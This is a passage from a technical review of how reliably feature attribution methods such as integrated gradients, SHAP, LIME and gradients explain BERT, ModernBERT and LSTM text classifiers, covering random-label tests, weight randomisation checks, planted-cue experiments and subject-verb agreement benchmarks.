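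The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to judge whether each feature affected the output and whether raising it would raise the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. For integrated gradients, a reference with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at zero.

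They did not test text. Their proof covers inputs that can change by small steps, though they write that it extends to discrete inputs with enough possible values. A word can only be present or absent, but a similar problem arises. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if absent, and compare three models on a text that contains both words.

| Model | Score of each word | Fall in output if one word is removed |
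|---|---|---|
| Needs both words: $x_1 x_2$ | ½ | 1 |
| Averages them: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | ½ | ½ |
| Needs only one: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | ½ | 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients with a reference of zero both give each word a score of ½ in all three models. If the words are "the" and "ships", a score of ½ for "the" could mean that the word is necessary for the output or that removing it would leave the output unchanged.

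These results apply to nouns and full stops alike, so they can't explain why one method highlights more stop words than another. The theorem doesn't cover attention weights or the plain gradient, which isn't complete. But it does weaken claims about the model that are based on word-class counts. If 34% of the top tokens under integrated gradients are stop words, it doesn't follow that removing them would change the output more, or less, than removing other words.

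Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They estimate that, for ten features and small numerical changes, roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the output responds, without false alarms. Checking whether a prediction changes when one particular full stop is removed takes only one more run, although the answer may depend on what, if anything, replaces it.

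## Tests on data with nothing to learn

Suppose a classifier trains on random token sequences with random labels. No token type or position can help it predict the label of a new sequence, so none deserves more credit than any other. If an attribution method still highlights full stops, or the last token, the task can't be the reason. Natural text doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because full stops end sentences, nouns follow determiners, and some words predict the label.

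Kamp, Bakker and Blok, whose 2025 paper distinguishes lexical bias from position bias, ran this experiment. They built three artificial datasets with inputs of 20 tokens. The first mixes nouns, determiners and full stops, the second full stops and commas, and the third various punctuation marks. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, on each dataset with ten random seeds. The classifiers reached an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of about 0.50, so they had learned nothing that carried over to new inputs. The researchers then applied the same six methods from the ferret library as in the shipyard example and recorded only the highest-scoring token in each input.

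### Three measures of bias

The top tokens form two distributions, one over the 20 positions and one over the types of token. To compare distributions, Kamp, Bakker and Blok use the Jensen–Shannon distance. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose a method picks a full stop in 90% of inputs and a comma in 10%, while an unbiased method would pick each half the time. The average of the two distributions is 70/30, and

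$$d = \sqrt{\tfrac12 (0.168) + \tfrac12 (0.126)} \approx 0.38$$

They use this distance in three measures. *Bias-cons* is the average distance between runs that differ only in their seed, so a low value means that different seeds give similar results. *Bias-agg* is the distance from a uniform distribution, in which every position or token type has the same share. *Bias-attr* is the distance from the other attribution methods.

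With 20 positions, a method that always picked the same one would have a Bias-agg of 0.92. Random picks wouldn't score exactly 0, because a finite number of them never spreads out perfectly. For $n$ random picks among $K$ positions, the distance is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{8\,n \ln 2}}$$

which is 0.06 for 1,000 picks and 0.02 for 10,000.

### Where the highlights fell

The table gives Bias-agg for position, followed by Bias-agg for token type.

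| Position / token type | Nouns, determiners, full stops: BERT | ModernBERT | Full stops, commas: BERT | ModernBERT | Various punctuation: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.05 / 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, unmultiplied | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.18 |
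| Integrated gradients, standard | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.23 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.23 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six settings. Its highest value was 0.66. The same value would result if one position held 76% of the top tokens and the other 19 shared the rest, or if the top tokens were spread evenly over only seven positions.

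Averaged over datasets and methods, position bias was 0.27 for BERT and 0.17 for ModernBERT, while lexical bias was 0.09 for BERT and 0.17 for ModernBERT. Kamp, Bakker and Blok describe this as a trade-off between the two biases, but with only two types of model, it could just as well be a coincidence.

On full stops and commas, ModernBERT's plain gradient had a position bias of 0.66 and a lexical bias of 0.01, so its highlights depended on position and hardly at all on which mark was there. In ordinary text, which usually ends in a full stop, a word-class count would record a preference for the last position as a preference for full stops. BERT's highlights did lean towards late positions in these experiments. But position bias can't fully explain the highlights in natural text, since the plain gradient highlighted less punctuation than any other method in Kamp and colleagues' e-SNLI study.

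The dataset with nouns also helps answer a question from that study: whether the plain gradient highlights nouns even when the model has learned nothing about them. For BERT, the plain gradient's lexical bias was very weak, at 0.04. If the three token types were equally common, that would mean about 38% for the favoured type and 31% for each of the others. The plain gradient's strong tendency to highlight nouns in e-SNLI therefore probably reflects something DistilBERT had learned. The same conclusion may not hold for ModernBERT, where the bias was 0.30, or roughly 68% for the favoured type and 16% for each of the others on the same assumption. Opposite preferences in different seeds could also cancel out and hide a bias.

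### Whether the network or the method is responsible

Kamp, Bakker and Blok controlled for position and token type, so they expect the bias to come from the method, not the model. They reason that if no token matters, only the method can have singled one out. But random labels only guarantee that no token is useful for predicting the label. The network still computes some function of its input, and that function may depend on some tokens more than others.

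A classifier might output 0.501 if the last token is a comma and 0.500 otherwise. It would be useless, but a perfectly faithful method would still highlight the last position every time and have a position bias of 0.92. Random highlights would have a bias near 0 but contain no information about the network.

Real networks may depend on particular tokens even when the labels are random. BERT and ModernBERT start from weights learned on ordinary text, where punctuation and the end of an input carry information, and a short round of training on random labels may not erase what they learned. Networks can also memorise random labels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training pictures right. Such a network has to rely on features that distinguish each training picture from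 the others, although these don't help it classify new pictures.

The results suggest that the networks are partly responsible. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient's position bias fell from 0.66 on full stops and commas to 0.05 on the various punctuation marks, while its lexical bias rose from 0.01 to 0.56. If the formula itself favoured certain positions, one would expect position bias on both datasets, since the formula was the same. An arithmetical cause is easier to imagine for lexical bias, because normalisation makes the gradient larger for tokens with short embeddings, and embedding length may differ between punctuation marks.

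For BERT, the average lexical distance between seeds was 0.19, about twice the average distance from uniform, so different seeds must have favoured different tokens. The method is the same for every seed, so these differences must come from the networks.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok also tested whether the distances between seeds could be due to chance. They simulated ten models with random highlights, measured the distance between them, and repeated this a thousand times. The real distances were significantly larger for every combination of model, method and dataset, with an average effect size of 3.3. They infer that there is a reproducible pattern across seeds, even if seeds disagree. I think it is safer to conclude only that at least some runs had highlights that weren't random, because the test measures disagreement. Ten seeds with exactly the same strong bias would have a distance near 0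 and fail the test.

Comparing methods on the same networks adds something that no comparison with a uniform distribution can. On full stops and commas with ModernBERT, position bias was 0.66 for the plain gradient and 0.07 for LIME. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two methods' distributions must be at least

$$0.66 - 0.07 = 0.59$$

The networks and inputs were the same, so this gap comes from the methods, but it doesn't show which method is wrong. The networks may really respond most to tiny changes in a few places, in which case the plain gradient is right to rank those places highest. If hiding whole tokens barely changes the output, LIME's scores will be mostly noise, and LIME will look unbiased only because noise spreads its top tokens evenly.

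In this dataset, one could check the highlights directly by replacing each full stop with a comma, or each comma with a full stop, one position at a time, and recording how the output changes. This takes 20 extra runs per input. If the changes were largest at the positions the plain gradient highlights, the gradient's position bias would be faithful to the model.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok found instead that the method furthest from the others was also furthest from uniform, in all six settings for position and in four of six for token type. They cautiously suggest that anomalous explanations are more likely to be unreliable. But the two distances are bound to be similar when most methods are close to uniform. If five methods spread their highlights evenly and a sixth does not, the sixth method's distance from the others is the same as its distance from uniform. The finding therefore adds little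 to the argument that the majority is more faithful.

Some token always ranks first, so reporting only the top token hides whether its score was large or tiny. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to 0 for all six methods, so they didn't reveal a problem with the plain gradient, but they suggest that these networks hardly responded to any single token. The raw scores of standard integrated gradients add up to the change in output, so a developer who saw them would at least have noticed that there was little to explain.

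### Causal sentences in every order

In a second experiment, Kamp, Bakker and Blok gave the same two types of model a task they could learn, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each input consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. They used 900 such triples for training and 100 for testing, each in all six possible orders, which gave 5,400 training inputs and 600 test inputs. Both models reached F1 scores above 0.98.

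The reordering provides a baseline for position. Each sentence comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two. If one sentence has the strongest causal signal wherever it stands, the highlights should therefore fall equally often on each position.

Position bias was mostly small. BERT's highlights fell more often on the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT's bias was 0.01 to 0.03 on non-causal texts, but on causal ones it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. A bias of 0.11 corresponds to about 46% of the highlights in one position and 27% in each of the other two. Here too, a preference for the last sentence may be faithful, because a classifier can give more weight to what comes last.

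LIME on BERT mostly ranked causal verbs such as "produce", "increases" and "weaken" highest. Integrated gradients on ModernBERT ranked some causal verbs highly too, but also punctuation, determiners, and topic words such as "temperature" and "regime", which Kamp, Bakker and Blok call less plausible choices. They give no counts. The two examples differ in both method and model, so either or both could explain the difference. The ModernBERT example also used the unmultiplied version of integrated gradients, whose scores may be little more than rounding errors in BERT-type models.

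The topic words may be a real shortcut. Some of the causal sentences that Kamp, Bakker and Blok give as examples are about climate and traffic, while some of the non-causal ones are about Russian politics. If that pattern held across the dataset, "temperature" would predict the label well, and a faithful method should highlight it.

All the methods highlighted more function words and punctuation in non-causal texts. The label for these texts depends on the absence of a causal verb, but attribution methods can only score tokens that are present.

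Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, deliberately created the same situation. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences, half with the name "John" and half with "James", and trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to tell the two groups apart. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. Across 100 models with different seeds, nearly all the relevance fell on the name. Then they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified the sentences perfectly, but for this class the scores were more even across the words. The highest average scores were at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

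These scores weren't noise. On average, one model's scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with the mean of the other models' scores, where random scores would give about 0. A correlation with a mean is higher than one between two individual models, because averaging removes the noise from one side. If the scores consist of a shared pattern plus independent noise, two single models would correlate at about

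$$0.7^2 \approx 0.5$$

About half of the variation between words came from a pattern that the models shared. Highlighting the area around the replaced word may well be faithful, because the model has to look there for "John". The relevance at the ends of the sentence is harder to explain, and Loncour and colleagues do not settle why it occurs.

### Randomising the weights

A related check, which needs no artificial text, is to replace some or all of a trained model's weights with random numbers and see whether the attributions change. If they don't, they can't depend on what the model has learned.

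Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers, along with the test on shuffled labels. They randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output. The plain gradient changed, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were random. Guided backpropagation is a variant that drops negative values during the backward pass through the network. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

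Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. Pixel rankings by absolute score stayed similar to the originals, but when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to multiplying by the input. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the input's outline remains in the scores.

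Tokens behave differently, because a token's score adds up hundreds of products. If the components of the gradient $g_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then gradient × input has

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } s_i = \sigma \lVert x_i \rVert$$

With random gradients, only the length of a token's embedding would consistently affect its rank. Tokens with long embeddings would reach the top more often, but which of them did so would change from one draw to the next.

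Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the check with a BERT sentiment classifier and integrated gradients in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). After they randomised the top layer, the median similarity between the old and new scores was close to zero, with or without multiplication by the input. They conclude that attributions are more sensitive to the model's weights for text than for images, because positive and negative components cancel when summed.

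There is a simpler explanation for a median of zero. The first layer to become random is the classifier on top, and its random weights $w$ are as likely to come out as $-w$. Reversing their signs reverses the output and with it every score:

$$w \to -w \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \to -f \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_i \to -s_i$$

If the label under study stays the same, the similarity is as likely to be positive as negative, so its median is zero even if the same words keep the largest absolute scores. This symmetry could also explain why the signed correlations of Adebayo and colleagues fell so quickly.

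In one example, Kokhlikyan and colleagues print scores from standard and unmultiplied integrated gradients for the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie". The number beside the scores, apparently their total, is 4.339 for the standard version and 0.00000024 for the unmultiplied one. A total this close to zero fits the suspicion that the unmultiplied scores are only rounding errors. Rounding errors would change with every new set of weights, so they would pass the check without containing any information about the model.

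Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, avoided the problem with signs by using L2 norms for the gradient methods. Using four BERT-type models and four datasets, they compared the top quarter of tokens from a trained model with the top quarter from a second trained model, which started from a different random classifier layer, and from an "untrained" model, whose classifier layers were random. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both top quarters divided by the number in at least one.

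| Jaccard similarity to the trained model (%) | Second trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would have a similarity of about 14%. The plain gradient's similarity of 69% means that the trained and untrained models shared about 82% of their top tokens. Only SHAP clearly distinguished the untrained model from a trained one.

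The comparison counts less against the gradient methods than it seems to, because most of the "untrained" model had been trained. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top and kept the rest of the first model, whereas they trained the second model separately. The untrained model therefore shared more weights with the first model than the second trained model did. A word that has no effect on the output of the shared layers can't affect the output of the first model or the untrained one, so a faithful method should rate it low in both.

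Grouping tokens seems to make the scores more dependable. *More Than Words* (2021), a follow-up from the same year, scored whole sentences instead of tokens. It reports that with SHAP, the scores for the trained and untrained models had less in common at the sentence level than at the token level in 10 of 12 cases, as they should. The results for integrated gradients were less clear.

Only one of these text studies looks at word types. *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* (2022) compared product descriptions using a method that marks the words that make two texts similar. When BERT had random weights, the method marked unhelpful pairs such as "cuffs" and "pleats", as well as connectors such as "and". It matched "denim" with "jeans" when BERT had its trained weights. This fits the idea that function words are highlighted when a model has learned nothing,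 but the paper gives only two examples, which can't establish it.

### What the weight check misses

A method can pass the weight check simply by being noisy. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that, for the similarity measure most common in image studies, random scores do about as well as any method can. A method does better on the check when its scores before and after the randomisation have a low covariance, and independent noise has a covariance of zero. The tests on random labels have the same weakness, since noise looks unbiased there too.

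They also showed why a faithful method may do badly. If only the upper layers become random, one can write the model as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ stands for the untouched lower layers and $g$ for the random ones. If $\phi$ ignores part of the input, then so does $f$, for every possible $g$. A faithful method has to give that part a low score both before and after. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly change the output at all. BERT has such connections too. In occlusion tests on images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although they did worse on the weight check.

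Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures on the sanity check to the choice of task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a method may rightly highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They therefore built pictures from two photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the relevant half for the trained one, so it passed the check it had failed before. A text with only one content word would pose the same problem as the single digit.

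These critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute whether the check can rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, treats both tests by Adebayo and colleagues as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

Random networks may be more useful as a baseline than as a pass-or-fail test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should compare any finding about a trained network with what the same analysis returns for randomised ones. Its title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests. Methods other than attribution can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones,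 even in larger models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into features that people can try to name. In decoder-only models with up to 7 billion parameters, features from random networks got interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones.

The same approach would improve word-class counts. Suppose stop words take 34% of the top places in a trained model. The usual base rate is their share of the text, but a better one would be their share of the top places when the same method runs on the same texts with randomised weights. That baseline would include any preference that comes from the formula or the architecture. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a simple test. If the trained model's share is higher than all 20, the probability of this happening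 by chance is

$$\frac{1}{20+1} \approx 0.048$$

A result like that would show that training had raised the share of stop words, but not whether the model now relies on them.

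## Tests where the important words are known

In another kind of test, researchers know in advance which words decide the model's output, so they can count how often a method ranks those words highest. They commonly either plant a cue in the training data that decides the label or use grammar, where one word determines the form of another. In "The keys on the table are", for example, "keys" requires "are" instead of "is".

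### Planted cues

Bastings and colleagues, who gave the "eastwood" example, set out a protocol for testing attribution methods with planted cues. A developer first chooses a type of cue, such as a single token that determines the label. The developer then samples texts from an ordinary dataset, inserts the cue at random places, labels each text according to the cue, and adds these texts to the original data, which made the datasets 20% larger in the experiments. The developer then trains one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone, and tests both on texts that all contain the cue. If the first model labels nearly all of these texts correctly and the second does no better than chance, the developer applies the attribution methods to the first model and counts how often each method ranks the cue tokens highest.

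The cues were made-up tokens, #0 and #1. In the *single token* version, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. In the *token in context* version, they mean this only if the text also contains another special token. In the *ordered pair* version, both tokens are present, and the label is 0 if #0 comes first and 1 if #1 does. To discourage the models from relying on one token of a pair, the researchers also inserted single tokens from the pairs into part of the original data without changing the labels.

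The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the cue texts right in every setting, while the models trained on the original data got 50%. The rest of the text therefore did not help to predict these labels. Results were similar when the cue always indicated the opposite of the text's original label.

The main measure is precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of cue tokens in a text, either one or two. If $D$ is the set of test texts,

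$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

If the cue is #0 and #1, and a method ranks #0 first and "great" second, precision for that text is 0.5. Bastings and colleagues used sentences about films, which average 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. A random pick would find a single cue token in about one in twenty film sentences. Each table cell gives precision for single tokens, tokens in context and ordered pairs.

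| | Film sentences | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
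| Integrated gradients, mask tokens | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| LIME, 3,000 partial texts | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| **LSTM** | | | |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
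| Integrated gradients, zeros | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 partial texts | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found nearly every cue, scoring 0.99. The cues were at random positions, so a method that strongly favoured particular positions could not have scored that high. The plain gradient can evidently pick up a strong signal despite its position bias on random labels.

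On the LSTM, the same score found only about half the tokens in all six settings with two-token cues. In the Wikipedia comments, readers would have had to go down 26 places in the ranking on average to find both tokens of a token-in-context cue. Gradient × input showed the opposite pattern, finding every single-token cue on the LSTM but only 29 to 59% on BERT. Its score on the LSTM fell from perfect for single tokens to 0.35 for tokens in context in the film reviews.

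Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm cut precision on BERT to about 0.4. If the software fed in the embeddings before BERT normalises them, these averages are only rounding errors, as the scores of unmultiplied integrated gradients may be. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger. The cue would then get the largest error in the text, but with an arbitrary sign, and would rank either first or near the bottom. The results for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments fit this. Precision was 0.41, but the cue's average rank was 48, so when it wasn't first, its average rank must have been about

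$$\frac{48 - 0.41}{0.59} \approx 81$$

Using a mean instead of a norm has misled researchers. Bastings and colleagues say this is why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token cues in only 12 to 13% of texts.

The precision of integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the reference input. For single tokens in the film reviews, it was 0.99 with mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. With zeros, the results equalled those of gradient × input in all nine settings, whether the path had 100 steps or 1,000. This could happen if the software shrank the whole input vectors before normalisation, because BERT's output would then stay the same along the path and extra steps would not change the result.

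LIME improved with more partial texts, but the gains levelled off. For ordered pairs in the film reviews, its precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 partial texts to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. Sampling noise therefore can't be the main cause of the remaining errors. LIME also usually did better when it replaced hidden words with BERT's token for unknown words than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

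These figures come from one training run per setting, so small differences may not hold up. The two checks on the models are also weaker evidence for pairs than for single tokens. In the token-in-context test, every text contains the extra token, so a model that ignored it and used only #0 or #1 would still get everything right. A faithful method would then highlight only one of the two supposed cue tokens and score little more than 0.5. The scattered single tokens in the training data discourage this strategy, but the checks can't rule it out. But on the Wikipedia comments, integrated gradients found 95% of the cue tokens for the LSTM, which suggests that the LSTM used both, so the gradient's score of 0.54 there looks like a failure of the method.

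A planted cue is easy to find because it is rare, has no other meaning and decides the label. A method that finds it may still miss evidence spread over twenty mildly positive words. New tokens may also have embeddings of unusual length, and in BERT a short vector tends to get a large gradient. Texts that contain #0 alone, where it is unrelated to the label, could test for this. If the gradient ranked #0 first there too, it might be responding to odd tokens more than to what decided the prediction. The precision figures can't show this because every test text contains a working cue.

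### Ordinary words as cues

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tested methods on ordinary words by joining sentences from different texts. In one set of these hybrid documents, each document contained ten sentences from newsgroup posts on various topics. A method scored a hit if its top word came from a post on the topic the model predicted.

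For an LSTM, the L2 norm of the gradient scored a hit in 25% of the documents, barely more than the 22% for random picks. LRP reached 79%, and LIMSSE, a version of LIME that runs the model on short stretches of text, reached 83%. This test uses more natural evidence than a planted token, but it is less exact, because a post about electronics can contain sentences about something else, and a full stop counts as a hit if it comes from the right post.

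Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used function words as the cue. They took 12,000 beer reviews, replaced the labels with random ones, and changed every article to "the" in reviews newly labeled positive and to "a" in those newly labeled negative. Nothing else in a review could predict its new label. They trained an LSTM with an attention layer, which classified more than 97% of the test reviews correctly, so it must have relied on the articles.

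The articles received 8.6% of the attention and made up 7.9% of the words, a representation ratio of only 1.09. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%. In a second version of the data, only the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label. The first model trained on this version put almost all its attention on these articles, but the pattern did not hold when the model was retrained. Over 11 runs, their share of the attention averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

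A reader of these attention maps would have had little reason to suspect that the articles mattered. The weights may still accurately show where the model got its information, because the vector at "beer" in "the beer" can encode that the article was "the".

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some of the words and then classify the text from those alone. When all the articles depended on the label, all but one of these models selected almost exactly the articles. The other tended to pick the first few words of the review. So it is possible to identify function words as the deciding ones. When only half the articles mattered, some of the models also selected articles that didn't matter.

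Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient, LIME and SHAP only on images, where they planted changes such as watermarks and blurring. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its scores in the changed areas, which covered 40% of the image on average. The beer reviews would also be a good test for these methods. They would be hard for occlusion, which misses redundant words, because the model may need only one of the articles in a review, and the example that Zhou and colleagues print has five.

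### Verbs and their subjects

In English, the subject determines whether a present-tense verb is singular or plural. Poerner and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network, including an LSTM, to predict the verb's number from the words before it. They checked whether each attribution method gave its highest score to the subject. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the subject is "link", but a method could mistakenly pick "editor", which is closer to the verb.

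| | Subject ranked first when the prediction was right (%) |
|---|---|
| LRP | 86–91 |
| DeepLIFT | 85–91 |
| Occlusion | 85–91 |
| Integrated gradients | 78–90 |
| Gradient × input | 56–81 |
| LIMSSE | 62–67 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 19–63 |
| Word just before the verb | 66–67 |
| Random word | 27 |

The ranges cover the four networks. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have beaten the L2 norm of the gradient on every network and done about as well as LIMSSE. LIMSSE runs the model on at most six words at a time, so it can't detect a link between words that are further apart. The gradient's norm also did poorly on the LSTM in the planted-cue tests but did well on BERT, which suggests that the type of network matters a great deal.

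Sometimes words other than the subject are also clues. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already signals a plural, as Poerner and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that such cases make the absolute figures unreliable but still allow a comparison between methods. The comparison is valid only if the exceptions affect all methods alike. A method that correctly highlighted "few" would score lower on such sentences than one that always picked nouns.

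Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the test to larger models that predict the next word, including a 16-layer transformer. A predicted verb such as "vote" depends on the topic as well as on grammar, so a high score for "polling station" could be correct. So that only grammar mattered, they replaced the model's last layer with one trained only to predict singular or plural. They did the same for gender, where the model had to predict the pronoun "he" or "she".

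A method passed if the noun it scored highest had the predicted number or gender. Random scores would pass about half the time. Ding and Koehn turned each vector into a score by multiplying it by the input, after finding that using a norm did much worse.

| Tests passed (%) | Number, natural text | Number, templates | Gender, natural text | Gender, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, gradient × input | 55.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 78.1 |
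| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 99.4 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 45.2 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 81.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 | 88.1 |

The test compares only nouns, so these pass rates don't measure how a method scores function words or punctuation. A method could give its highest score in every sentence to "the" or to a comma and still pass every time.

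Ding and Koehn used a second test to check the scores of the other words. They replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" with "woman", and measured how closely the scores for the whole text correlated before and after. On the number templates, SmoothGrad passed 95% of the noun comparisons for the LSTM, but its scores correlated at only about 0.49 when the nouns changed. Integrated gradients passed fewer comparisons, at 89%, but its scores were more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.7. A method can thus rank two nouns correctly while its scores for the rest of the sentence are unstable.

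They also compared each model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, on the doubtful assumption that the two reach their answers in similar ways. Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, tested RoBERTa and its smaller imitator, DistilRoBERTa, on phrases like "The women near John remember". RoBERTa preferred the right verb form in 65.9% of cases and DistilRoBERTa in 32.4%. If two models disagree that often, a faithful method may have to give them different scores.

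### Whether a miss is the fault of the method or the model

Grammar determines which word should decide whether a verb is singular or plural, but a model may use another word. Ding and Koehn give the example "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", which isn't the subject. Ding and Koehn take this as a sign that the model may have been right for the wrong reason. The example still counts as a pass in their test because "recovery" is singular, like the subject "fact".

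Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, describes the dispute. Poerner and colleagues assume that the model uses the subject and judge attribution methods by whether they highlight it. Hao assumes that the attribution method LRP works and uses it to judge whether the model finds the subject. Both studies count how often the subject has the highest score, and a low count can't show which assumption was wrong.

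Across Hao's ten sentence templates, the subject had the largest score in 16% to 65% of cases. The 65% came from the simplest template, in which the LSTM saw only two words, such as "The senators", before choosing between "laugh" and "laughs". The LSTM always chose correctly on this template. In the other 35% of cases, "The" must have had the larger score, although it is the same for singular and plural nouns.

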